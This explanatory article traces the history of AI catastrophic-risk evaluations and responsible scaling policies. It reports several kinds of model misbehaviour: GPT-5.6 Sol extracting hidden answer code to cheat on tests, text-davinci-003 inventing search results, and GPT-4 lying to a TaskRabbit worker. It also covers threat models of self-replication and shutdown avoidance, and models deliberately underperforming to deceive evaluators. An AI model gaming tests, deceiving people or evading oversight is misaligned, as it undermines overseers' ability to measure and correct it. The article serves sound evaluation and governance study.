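# AI evaluations as a way to reduce catastrophic risk: why the case for them was made, largely given up and made again

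## What is an AI evaluation, and how could one reduce risk?

An AI evaluation, or eval, is a systematic test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Most evals measure everyday matters like accuracy, usefulness or bias. Since 2023 a smaller group of researchers has tested models for signs that they could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping their developer's control. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for such tests. Researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and nonprofits wrote it, and it concerns harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

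Those three companies are frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models. Supporters of the testing hoped its results would change what developers and governments do. People who worry about catastrophe have disagreed about how that would happen, and many have changed their minds since 2023, so it helps to distinguish the test itself from the argument that testing makes people safer.

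### What a test measures

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something, such as help with a cyberattack, when testers try to get its best performance. An alignment evaluation tests how a model tends to behave, for example whether it deceives its users or exceeds its permissions. In *A starter guide for Evals*, Marius Hobbhahn describes this as the difference between what a model "can" do and what it "wants" to do. A very powerful model might be able to create a new pandemic virus but be aligned enough never to do it.

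Arguments that a model is safe tend to start with its capabilities, because a model that cannot do the dangerous thing is safe whatever its tendencies. Shevlane and colleagues suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if it is capable enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. The case for safety has to rest on good behaviour or safeguards only if a model has such capabilities.

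Testers start from a threat model, a concrete description of how a system could cause a catastrophe. Apollo Research, the evaluation organisation that Hobbhahn runs, told the US standards agency NIST that testers without one risk measuring the wrong property. Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group now known as METR, described the procedure to Daniel Filan in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*. The testers write down how something very bad might happen, work out what the model would have to do along the way, and turn those activities into repeatable tasks. An ordinary benchmark is usually just a set of questions, and often nobody has worked out what a high score would show about how dangerous the model is.

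In an early example, Barnes (2023), in *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, described a threat model in which an AI system copies itself onto new servers, acquires money and computing power, and becomes hard to shut down. One of the tasks her team drew from it was a small programming job, in which the model had to find the code that let it use a computer and add a reminder of how much text it could still take in. The team gave the task to text-davinci-003, then one of OpenAI's most capable public models. The model searched the file sensibly and got a blank result, but then reported matches that did not exist and summarized them. Barnes concluded that the model was too confused about its situation for further training to fix the problem, so this particular threat was not yet real.

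That last step matters because a model may fail a task only because the testers did not try hard enough to bring out its full ability. This effort, which can involve prompts, tools or further training, is called elicitation. Barnes's team wrote software that let the model run commands, and their method also allowed for fine-tuning, extra training on a narrow kind of task. Even thorough elicitation has a limit. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can show a model has at least a certain level of ability, but can't rule out that it has more.

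### From a score to a decision

In June 2026 METR (2026) published a summary of its pre-release tests of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks came from a fixed suite of software problems. The score was a "time horizon", which is how long a task would take a skilled person, in hours, if the model succeeds at tasks of that length half the time.

The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting the cheating as failure, as METR normally does, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours of human work. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what the test suite can reliably measure. Dropping those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not regard any of the three numbers as robust.

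METR still judged, from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the general trend in AI progress, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It therefore believed that the model fell short of the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a developer has said it will act. A frontier safety policy is a developer's published rules on thresholds, tests and safeguards, and the Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's. OpenAI was responsible for deciding whether to release the model. METR's conclusion relied heavily on human judgement as well as the test score, which matters for any policy that ties a decision to a test result.

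The link between an evaluation and a decision is clearer when the developer states it. For example, Anthropic wrote that its tests of Claude Opus 4.5 had informed its decision to deploy the model under the "AI Safety Level 3 Standard", one of the sets of safeguards in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

Other tests give useful information, but no score on them obliges anyone to act. In October 2026 the company Scale AI released one such test, DualChem, which it built with the US government's AI testing centre. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the best of roughly 30 models got about 67% right, and models answered most of the questions that they themselves had marked as open to misuse.

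Hobbhahn compares evaluations to testing in a pandemic. An evaluation does not make a model safer unless somebody acts on the result, just as a test does not cure anyone.

### Five routes from a result to safety

A theory of change explains step by step how a piece of work should produce its intended outcome. Theories of change for evaluations differ mainly in who acts on the result and what makes them act, and five of them come up repeatedly.

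1. The developer learns something and acts on it. Shevlane and colleagues list what it could do after a worrying result: study the cause, change the training method, train a weaker model, delay or pause a training run, or hold back the release.
2. A result triggers a promise that the developer made earlier. Barnes was already proposing such if-then commitments in early 2023: if a model reaches a stated threshold, then stated safeguards or a pause will follow.
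3. A demonstration persuades outsiders. This is an example built to show that a dangerous ability or behaviour exists, and Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* suggests that evidence of superhuman hacking, for instance, might lead policymakers to require safety measures or to slow AI progress.
4. An outside evaluator checks the developer's claims. In March 2026 METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, for which Anthropic had shared an unredacted copy.
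5. A law attaches consequences to results. *Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes that regulation based on evaluations should halt AI development if the tests show unacceptable danger, and also if nobody can adequately justify the assumptions behind the tests.

One test could reduce risk in several ways at once. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it gave OpenAI information, compared the model with a threshold OpenAI had set in advance, and put an outsider's opinion on the record.

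Each of these routes can fail in a different way. A developer that learns of a danger still has to want to act on it, even with competitors close behind. A promise has to hold even when keeping it becomes hard. A demonstration needs an audience that is not already convinced, and an outside check depends on the checker's access and freedom to publish. METR warned readers not to treat its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that drew on non-public information. A law could in principle fix several of these weaknesses, if one were passed. Apollo Research wrote in 2023 that auditors' recommendations need regulatory authority behind them to improve safety reliably.

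### Who does the testing

METR began as ARC Evals, a project inside the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and became a separate nonprofit in December 2023. Donations pay for most of its work. METR says it has taken no funding from AI companies, although it uses their models extensively for free.

Apollo Research, which also started in 2023, focuses on scheming, where an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. According to *About Apollo*, it is now a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated public purpose) and, alongside its research, is building a tool to monitor AI agents.

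The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after release. According to its *About* page, it has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

The American counterpart is NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It works through voluntary agreements with developers. ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that it receives $10 million a year, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Under an executive order of June 2026, companies can choose to let federal officials try their most advanced models as much as 30 days ahead of a release. CBS News found in *White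 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that neither side has to publish the results of a review or even say that one took place.

Developers also have their own test teams. Shevlane and colleagues thought that nothing could replace these teams, because they know how the company designed the model and can examine it more deeply than outsiders can. Developers usually publish some of the results in a "system card" that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, covers the tests that its RSP calls for and the model's alignment.

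### What people gave up, and what they kept

Although people in this field say that they have given up on evaluations, the amount of testing has grown. By the end of 2025 the UK institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, and more of them that year than ever before, according to its director in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). METR's *Updates* page lists pre-release evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Between those two evaluations, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

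Many people gave up on a theory of how evaluations would reduce risk, above all the hope that developers would keep their promises to stop when the tests looked bad. Someone who loses that hope can still run the same tests for another reason, so an increase in testing doesn't show that the old reason was sound.

METR's descriptions of itself illustrate the shift. When it was called ARC Evals, it raised the possibility on its home page of certifying companies that showed a commitment to safety, under voluntary standards that it would propose. METR now says its job is to publish evidence so that the public, governments and companies can make informed decisions. It says it "previously" worked on tying safeguards to measured capabilities, and notes that many developers have since adopted policies based on the idea. Much of its output in 2026 consists of reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and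 attempts to defeat the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents.

Apollo Research has moved in a similar direction. In a September 2026 blog post, it argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, which originated much earlier in development. It called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

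The change was only partial. ARC Evals already said that it aimed to assess risks accurately rather than to argue for faster or slower progress, and METR could say the same today. Shevlane and colleagues had already included outside checking by independent auditors in their 2023 plan, and noted that the supply of such auditors was underdeveloped.

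## Why did researchers doubt evaluations before GPT-4, and what changed?

Many of the people most worried about advanced AI used to think testing it would do little good. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher who has worked at METR, describes such a change of mind in *How my views on AI(S) have changed over the last 5.5 years*. In 2018, when starting a PhD, Chan thought behavioural evaluations, which judge an AI system only by what it does, would be "basically useless" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything a human can. By 2024, Chan thought tests for dangerous capabilities could be "an important governance tool".

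Chan's later opinion is narrower than the earlier one, and someone could consistently hold both. In 2018 Chan doubted every kind of behavioural test of a very advanced system, while in 2024 Chan was discussing only capability tests and valued them for their use in governance. Between those years Chan stopped believing that a technical solution to alignment would be enough to prevent a catastrophe, and came to think that governance was needed as well. So part of what changed was the purpose Chan wanted evaluations to serve.

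### Why testing looked hopeless

The most serious doubt was that an AI system might deceive its evaluators. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that a system which understands its situation can choose its outputs to mislead the people watching it. Its behaviour therefore can't settle any question it might deceive them about, including how intelligent it is. If he is right, even capability tests can't be trusted, because a dangerous system has a reason to do badly on them.

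Holden Karnofsky explained similar worries to a general audience in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, a post on the blog Cold Takes. He was then helping run Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. Karnofsky wished AI safety were like car safety, where a test crash gives a fairly good idea of what happens in a real one. Suppose developers catch an AI system deceiving people, change its training, and then catch it less often. The new training may have made the system more honest, or it may have made it better at lying or at judging when someone would catch it. Karnofsky called this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times while hiding his drug use.

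He also worried that a system might behave well while humans are in charge and differently once it has a real chance to take over. Volkswagen once programmed cars to turn on their emissions controls only in laboratory tests, and on the road they emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide. Regulators can check for that by driving the car, but nobody can safely check what an AI system would do with a real opportunity to disempower humanity.

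The AI systems of the time were also too weak for such tests to be informative. They rarely seemed to deceive or manipulate their supervisors, and Karnofsky was not sure that developers could train them to do so even if they tried. He compared safety research on them to studying human medicine using only lab mice.

Another reason for doubt was the expectation of a sudden jump in capabilities. Yudkowsky thought that rapid gains were likely and would break many safety properties at about the same time. He modeled this on human evolution, in which most technology, including contraception, arrived in one fast burst near the end. In 2018, Chan held a similar view: AGI seemed to require several key insights that were still missing, so progress could be abrupt once they came. People in the field treated a doubling of the economy over four years as a sign of a gradual transition, and Chan put the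 chance of one ever happening below 30%. If AI can suddenly go from harmless to lethal, a reassuring test result this year is very weak evidence that next year's model will be safe.

Yudkowsky also objected that even a correct warning might not help. If DeepMind discovered that its system was planning to kill everyone and refused to run it, Facebook might still destroy the world two years later. Better tests alone can't solve that problem, because it comes from competition between developers. This objection gets less attention than his others, but it matters more for theories of how evaluations could reduce risk.

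### A team that started anyway

Some of these doubts weakened as language models improved. Until OpenAI's GPT-2 appeared in 2019, Chan did not believe that training larger models on more data would keep producing more intelligent behaviour. Afterwards, Chan moved the expected date for human-level AI from the 2050s to before 2035 and began to expect bumpy but somewhat incremental progress. Incremental progress makes testing much more attractive because people could study almost-dangerous models before anyone had a dangerous one.

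At the time, people in the field associated this gradual picture with Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The best-known evaluations team started there, probably not by coincidence. Barnes led the team and reported to Christiano, and it was already recruiting in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. In *Evaluations project ARC is hiring a researcher and a webdev*, the team said it wanted measurements that developers could tie promises to. For example, a company could promise that if its model reached some level of capability, it would not train a larger one until it had reached some level of alignment. The team expected to find either clear barriers that kept current models from gaining power or "scary demos" of a model getting past them. It preferred to see AI systems try to take over the world while they still had no chance of succeeding.

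Karnofsky advised this team around the time he wrote about how hard AI safety is to measure. He saw no contradiction. He thought the lab mice problem was temporary, and wanted researchers to deliberately train models to deceive so that they could study the behaviour while it was fairly harmless. So the sceptics and the testers overlapped, rather than forming two separate camps, one of which won.

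### Barnes's argument in 2023

Barnes made the case for evaluations in early 2023, in a talk at an effective altruism conference in the San Francisco Bay Area. She began by asking why anyone would build an AI system that could end humanity. She thought they probably wouldn't do it on purpose. More likely, they would wrongly think the system was safe, or they would know it was risky but feel that somebody else was about to do something dangerous anyway, or some mixture of the two.

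A trustworthy test could help in both cases. It would correct the developer who had misjudged the risk. For the developer under pressure, it would provide a condition precise enough for rivals to agree on, so that everyone whose model reached a given level would take the same precautions. A company is freer to be careful if it knows that its competitors have accepted the same rule. This partly answers Yudkowsky's point about the second developer, but only if that developer also accepts the rule.

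Barnes thought any reasonable person would accept a rule that only stopped them from building something that would kill everyone. The obstacles were that nobody could measure well whether a system was that dangerous, and that companies had little reason to trust the auditors. She also thought people who disagreed about the danger might still agree on what to do if particular warning signs appeared, especially if the less worried side did not expect those signs soon. She planned to write good standards in full and persuade some friendly companies to adopt them. She would then ask governments to make the standards mandatory, and she expected officials to be glad that the work had been done for them.

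The part about unexpected warning signs has a weakness. When a company makes a promise because it does not expect to have to keep it, the promise is weak evidence of what the company will do if those signs appear.

Barnes thought the scheme might gain about a year at a point when models were very capable. Extra time would be useful then because the models could help with alignment research. She said she was not sure exactly how the work would have its effect. Even a failed attempt to get agreement would be informative, since people in AI safety disagreed so much about how hard agreement would be to reach.

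Her answer to the problem of deception was that nobody was yet relying on a model's good behaviour. When her team tried to get text-davinci-003 to gain power, the model didn't refuse, but it lacked the ability. If a later model hid its abilities, testers could train it further on the task, and only an extremely advanced system should be able to avoid improving under that training. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, took a similar view in *When can we trust model evaluations?*. He thought behavioural tests would probably be enough to evaluate capabilities, but that evaluating alignment would probably require understanding what goes on inside the model.

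So the evaluators had avoided the old objection more than they had refuted it, and it returned as models improved. In a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Barnes discussed o1, an OpenAI model that could write thousands of words of reasoning, hidden from outside testers, before it answered. She did not think the model was likely to be using this reasoning to plan a mediocre score. But she worried that a weak model and a dangerous one hiding its abilities would produce the same result, giving testers no reason to change their minds about which one they had.

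### "It falls over at step 4"

Barnes's talk used a test of autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself and spreads, as its worked example. Her team chose it because many stories of catastrophe include a stage like this, and it would probably come before more exotic dangers such as an AI system rapidly improving itself. She acknowledged that the test missed other threats. A model might help someone make a biological weapon even if it were very bad at operating a computer, or a popular chatbot might push millions of users in some direction.

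To run the test, the team wrote a small program that turned the language model into an agent. The program gave the model a goal, an explanation that it was running on a cloud server, and three commands. One ran code on the server, another started a new copy of the model and gave it part of the task, and the third let the model write out its reasoning without taking any action. The tasks were parts of the larger threat, such as writing a convincing scam message, paying for a new server, getting a language model to run there, or hiring a person to do whatever the model could not. When a step would have hurt someone, a researcher made up a plausible response so that the test could continue.

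On the programming task, the copy of text-davinci-003 that made up search results was doing the search for another copy, which received the made-up summary and had no way to detect that it was false. In other runs, the model confused the server, the program and itself, and it fairly often deleted all the files on the server it was using.

A few years earlier, she said, it would hardly have made sense to ask whether a language model could copy itself, because it only predicted text. Now a tester could report that the model completed steps 1 to 3, failed at step 4 and had another problem at step 10. Unlike "AI isn't dangerous yet", this is a claim that other people can check, and they can run the same steps on the next model. ARC Evals gave "This AI model can't autonomously replicate" as an example of a safety argument, by which it meant a simple case that anyone could verify by experiment.

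It is harder to tell from such a result how close the model is to succeeding. A model that fails at step 4 might need only one small fix to finish, or it might fail twenty more times after that. To find out, Barnes's team corrected some of the model's mistakes by hand and checked whether it then completed the task or failed in new ways. This made the tests expensive and subjective. The expense didn't bother Barnes much, because a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training can spend a few percent of that on checking for catastrophic risks. Subjectivity was the bigger problem, because a rule that binds companies shouldn't depend on whether the auditor likes them.

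### What ARC found out about GPT-4

OpenAI gave ARC early access to several versions of GPT-4 and described the results in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). ARC used much the same method to test whether GPT-4, running on a cloud server with a small amount of money, could earn more, set up copies of itself and make itself harder to stop. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, hiding its traces on a server, and using the odd-job website TaskRabbit to get humans to do simple things.

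The versions of GPT-4 that ARC tested were ineffective at replicating, gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. But ARC had not been able to fine-tune the model, and it never had the final version, which had a longer memory for text and solved some problems better. On the day it launched GPT-4, OpenAI said that ARC would still need to run experiments on the final version, with its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reliably judge the launched model's risky capabilities.

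The public mostly remembered one anecdote, in which GPT-4 hired a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether GPT-4 was a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was, and told the worker it had a vision impairment.

The full run, which ARC Evals later published in *The TaskRabbit example*, is less impressive than the short version. According to its instructions, the model could not solve CAPTCHAs, should hire a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service, and already had a TaskRabbit login, a false name and a debit card with $250. A researcher operated the web browser for the model. When the model got stuck at a second login puzzle, it planned to pass the job to another copy of itself. The researcher deleted that plan and wrote in a hint to go back to the worker. The model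 did come up with the lie itself, but the run failed because the last CAPTCHA had expired by the time the model came back with the answer, and the researcher did not want to bother the worker any further.

ARC Evals explained that it had allowed this sort of help to explore abilities just beyond the reach of current models. That was reasonable, but it makes the episode a demonstration rather than a measurement of what GPT-4 could do alone. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of surprising AI behaviour, still retells the story more than three years later, while noting how heavily humans had engineered it.

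Later evidence suggests that the overall verdict was about right. In August 2023 *ARC Evals new report* announced a more careful study. The launched GPT-4 completed three more tasks than an early version, so it mattered that ARC had not tested the final model. ARC Evals still thought it highly unlikely that casual users who could not fine-tune the model would get close to autonomous replication. Barnes told Filan in 2024 that her team had forecast how quickly the public would get GPT-4 to do things the testers had thought impossible, and that the number of such surprises was at the low end of the forecast.

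The people who did the work were cautious about what it showed. In slides for a late 2023 talk, Thomas Broadley, an engineer at ARC Evals, called the GPT-4 tests a good first step that should not become the standard. He described the August study, most of which he had reproduced in a week, as only weak evidence that GPT-4 could not replicate autonomously. His worries about the whole approach included models failing tests on purpose, an objection Yudkowsky had already raised.

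### How evaluation became popular

ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and showed the general public what language models could do. GPT-4 followed in March 2023. In May, Shevlane and colleagues published their case for testing models for extreme risks. A few days later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

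Governments then needed a way to respond. In July, seven AI companies promised the White House to have their models tested internally and externally before release. Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy in September. In November, Britain hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration calling for better evaluation metrics and tools for safety testing. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit, and the United States announced its own.

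Evaluation was attractive to a minister in that position because it gave a new public body a clear technical job without requiring anyone to decide yet how dangerous AI was. The companies had also already agreed to it.

### Evidence, money or convenience?

The order of events suggests that the enthusiasm came at least partly from better evidence. ARC's team existed before ChatGPT, and well before any government asked for tests, so official demand can explain why the field grew but not why it began. The timing fits better with Chan's account, in which models had become good enough to attempt dangerous tasks and were improving gradually enough for the attempts to serve as a warning.

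That evidence addressed only some of the doubts. It showed that testers could learn something from current models, but not that tests would work on a model that was trying to deceive them. There was also almost no evidence about whether a developer would stop after a bad result, because GPT-4 had more or less passed. On that question, people relied on arguments like Barnes's.

Social influence probably also played a part. One reader replied that Chan's changes of mind were so typical of people working on AI risk in the Bay Area that the list could almost serve as a summary of theirs, and Chan roughly agreed. The similarity could mean that many people drew the same conclusion from the same evidence, or that they influenced each other. Chan had also removed some views about the leading AI companies from the public version, explaining that they might annoy METR and that its communications staff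 had not checked them. Published accounts of why people changed their minds may therefore omit some of the more awkward reasons.

A less flattering explanation appears in *What's the deal with evals*, a forum post from early 2025 that described funders as "particularly enchanted" with evaluations. The post saw the logic of using good measurements to convince policymakers, but doubted that careful measurement would be more persuasive than vague impressions in a public argument. One commenter guessed that funders liked evaluations because they produce something concrete to point to, which theoretical research and policy work often don't. The commenter added that AI companies like evaluations, so a funder who pays for one can expect the companies to use it and stay on good terms with them. This is speculation about motives, and neither writer offers figures. The explanation also fits the field's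 growth better than its beginning, when ARC's project had a handful of staff and contractors.

The plan's appeal to developers was no secret. Barnes had designed it to be easy for companies to accept, and her team could not have tested GPT-4 before release without OpenAI's cooperation. Karnofsky said on 80,000 Hours that people should be able to support measuring a risk before deployment, whichever risk worried them. This broad appeal is probably the best single explanation for how quickly evaluation spread in 2023. People who did and did not expect a catastrophe could agree to run the test without settling in advance what would happen if the result was bad.

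## How were test results meant to make developers stop?

In September 2023, some of the people behind the tests also proposed how developers should respond to the results. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR asked AI developers to write down how capable a model they could handle safely, and what they would do if a model went past that point. Such a policy consists of if-then commitments like the ones Barnes had proposed earlier that year. METR credited much of the idea to Christiano, and Karnofsky helped develop it and encouraged companies to adopt it.

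### From a threat to a pause

Karnofsky works through a threat model involving chemical and biological weapons in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Few people know how to make such a weapon, and even fewer of them want to. But an AI model that could do the job of an expert adviser would give that knowledge to anyone who could use it.

The threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, defines the threat more precisely. He imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no relevant expertise. A model reaches the tripwire if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

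Nobody can run the most direct test, which would be to give such people a laboratory and the model and see how many succeed. Testers could get fairly close by using a harmless pathogen that is about as hard to produce, but this is slow and expensive. Most tests in 2024 were much simpler, such as sets of questions about chemistry or biology. These are informative mainly when the model does badly, because a model that can't answer easy questions is probably a poor adviser, while one that answers them well may or may not be a good one. So a developer that relies on easy questions has to act on a high score before it knows whether the model is dangerous.

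In this example, acting on it means making sure that even determined users reliably fail to get the dangerous advice out of the model, and that terrorists are very unlikely to get hold of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests, so refusals don't protect much without good security.

METR described a different kind of stop for each of these safeguards that a developer lacked. If the developer couldn't prevent misuse, it would have to keep everyone from using the model, including its own staff. If it couldn't protect the weights, it would have to avoid building more models with the same capability until it could. For the most extreme capabilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, METR thought a policy might commit to an indefinite pause.

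### The first policies

Anthropic (2023) wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy with advice from METR and published it a week before METR's guide. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. A chess program would be at level 1. Anthropic put Claude 2, its newest model, at level 2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous capabilities but was too unreliable to add much risk.

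A model reached level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with what people could already do with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a list of tasks related to autonomous replication. It counted even if it needed extra work to show the capability, as long as that work cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

Anthropic spelled out what would happen when a test raised the alarm. If the security measures for the next level were ready, it would turn them on and carry on training. If they weren't, it would pause training and investigate, with three possible outcomes:

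- If the alarm had been too sensitive, Anthropic would write new tests, revise the policy and resume training.
- If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
- If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down the weights, and senior executives would decide whether the danger justified deleting them.

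Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. In a statement on *Responsible Capability Scaling* for the British government, it called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy. The first of the three outcomes looks like the weak point, because the company that wants to resume training also decides whether the alarm was too sensitive. Anthropic's board did at least have to approve any revision of the policy, after consulting a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

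OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial version of its own policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. It rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk, including cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI would release only models rated medium or below, and would continue to develop only those rated high or below. The ratings took safeguards into account, so OpenAI could release a model with a dangerous capability if safeguards brought its rating down to medium. According to the forum summary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI planned to run the tests at least every time the effective computing power used in training doubled. The summary was favourable but expressed hope that OpenAI would lower the thresholds in the final version.

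Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, was looser. It listed "critical capability levels" but, as Karnofsky pointed out for the Carnegie Endowment, left the company to decide case by case which safeguards each level required. If a model reached a test threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would either put the model on hold or take other steps, such as designing more precise tests.

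Later that month, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how they would keep the risks below them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguards could keep its risks below the thresholds. But the companies would set the thresholds themselves, with input from their governments. Most had not yet written a policy, and they had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to do so. After that summit Anthropic welcomed the companies' commitments, but said governments needed to enforce transparency about the plans. Anthropic has since rebuilt its own policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), largely around a safety roadmap and regular risk reports.

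### How early the alarm has to sound

An alarm that sounds only once a model is dangerous is too late, since the model has probably been improving since the last test and the safeguards take time to install. A simple example with invented numbers shows how large the safety margin might need to be. Suppose that:

- a model's dangerous ability doubles every 4 months
- testers examine it every 6 months
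- better elicitation would double its score
- safeguards take 2 months to install.

In the worst case, the model scores just below the alarm level on one test. By the next test, 6 months later, its ability has grown by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. It can also do twice as much as the testers realise, which gives another factor of 2. The alarm now sounds, but the developer continues training while it spends 2 months installing the safeguards, and the model's ability grows by a further 2^0.5, or about 1.4. Altogether:

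2^1.5 × 2 × 2^0.5 = 8

So the alarm has to sound at one eighth of the dangerous level for the safeguards to be ready in time.

If the developer instead pauses as soon as the alarm sounds, the last factor disappears, and the alarm can be set at a bit more than one sixth of the dangerous level. The difference is small because the safeguards in the example are quick to install. If they took a year, a developer that kept training would need its alarm at about 1/45 of the dangerous level, while one that paused could leave its alarm where it was. The promise to pause therefore matters most when safeguards are slow to install. Karnofsky thought that good enough information security could take years to build, and that nobody could say how long the necessary breakthroughs in alignment would take.

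A large margin has a drawback too, because it leads to false alarms. If the alarm is set at one eighth of the dangerous level, a model that sets it off could still be three doublings, or a year, away from being dangerous. Companies won't put up with many alarms like that, and METR worried that it might not be possible to build tests that reliably caught early warning signs without constantly raising false alarms.

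Anthropic measured its safety margin in effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as more computing power. It planned to test a model after every fourfold increase and aimed for the tests to trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which the model would reach the next level. Even in the worst case, this left room for effective compute to grow by another factor of 1.5 while the tests ran. Anthropic also planned to test every three months to catch improvements from better tools or fine-tuning. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, put the chance that the level 3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at well over 90%, although he called the tests extremely rough. This approach assumes that a developer can tell how far a score is from real danger, which is much harder to measure than computing power.

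### Why one company's promise is not enough

A careful developer can use the arithmetic to decide when to stop, but also has competitors. Suppose companies A and B each have a model that has just set off the alarm, and each can stop or race ahead. The payoffs below are also invented, and higher numbers are better for the company.

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
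| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B stops and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A company can try to escape this by promising to stop if the other one does. If both make and keep this promise, neither can race alone, so they get either 3 each or 1 each. But A has to know whether B's model has reached the threshold and whether B has really stopped. If B can just claim that its model is still harmless and continue training, A's promise will leave A with nothing. A test that both companies trust would let A check whether B's model has reached the threshold. To check whether B has stopped, A would also need some way to monitor B's training.

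A convincing test could also change the payoffs. If it persuades A's leaders that their model might kill them along with everyone else, they may value winning the race alone at less than 4. If they value it at less than 3, A would rather stop than cheat, as long as B stops. But A would still race if it expected B to.

The first policies mostly didn't make this kind of promise. Anthropic's commitment to pause depended on the capabilities of its own models. It ruled out using other companies' models as an excuse not to pause, because doing so could lead to a "race to the bottom". The exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Otherwise, Anthropic had promised to pause even if it ended up with the 0 in the table.

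METR suggested a wider exception that would let a developer continue if it believed its competitors' progress was unacceptably dangerous and had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe.

Siméon Campos, who worked on technical standards for AI, called this the "white knight clause" and argued that it destroyed the commitment. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), he pointed out that every company thinks of itself as one of the good ones, so any of them could use the clause. He suggested that companies instead promise to follow strict safety measures if all other large developers did the same, with reliable enforcement and an exemption from competition law. This is much closer to the promise that would solve the problem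 in the table, but it is also much harder to arrange and would not bind anyone until the last large company had joined.

### The argument over whether to support it

Campos was taking part in a wider dispute among people worried about catastrophe, which broke out in October 2023, just before the summit at Bletchley Park. They disagreed more about what to ask for than about the danger. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky put the risk of misaligned AI running the world at between 10% and 90% if developers built it soon and in roughly the current way. He said he would pause AI development worldwide immediately if it were up to him. Christiano also thought a lasting global pause that covered computer hardware would reduce risk more than good company policies would.

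They backed the policies anyway because they thought, as Barnes had, that people who disagreed about the danger could still accept a conditional promise. Karnofsky also feared that a campaign for an immediate pause would produce a bad partial one. For instance, a ban on large training runs might leave companies free to improve their chips and methods, so progress could be extremely fast once the ban ended.

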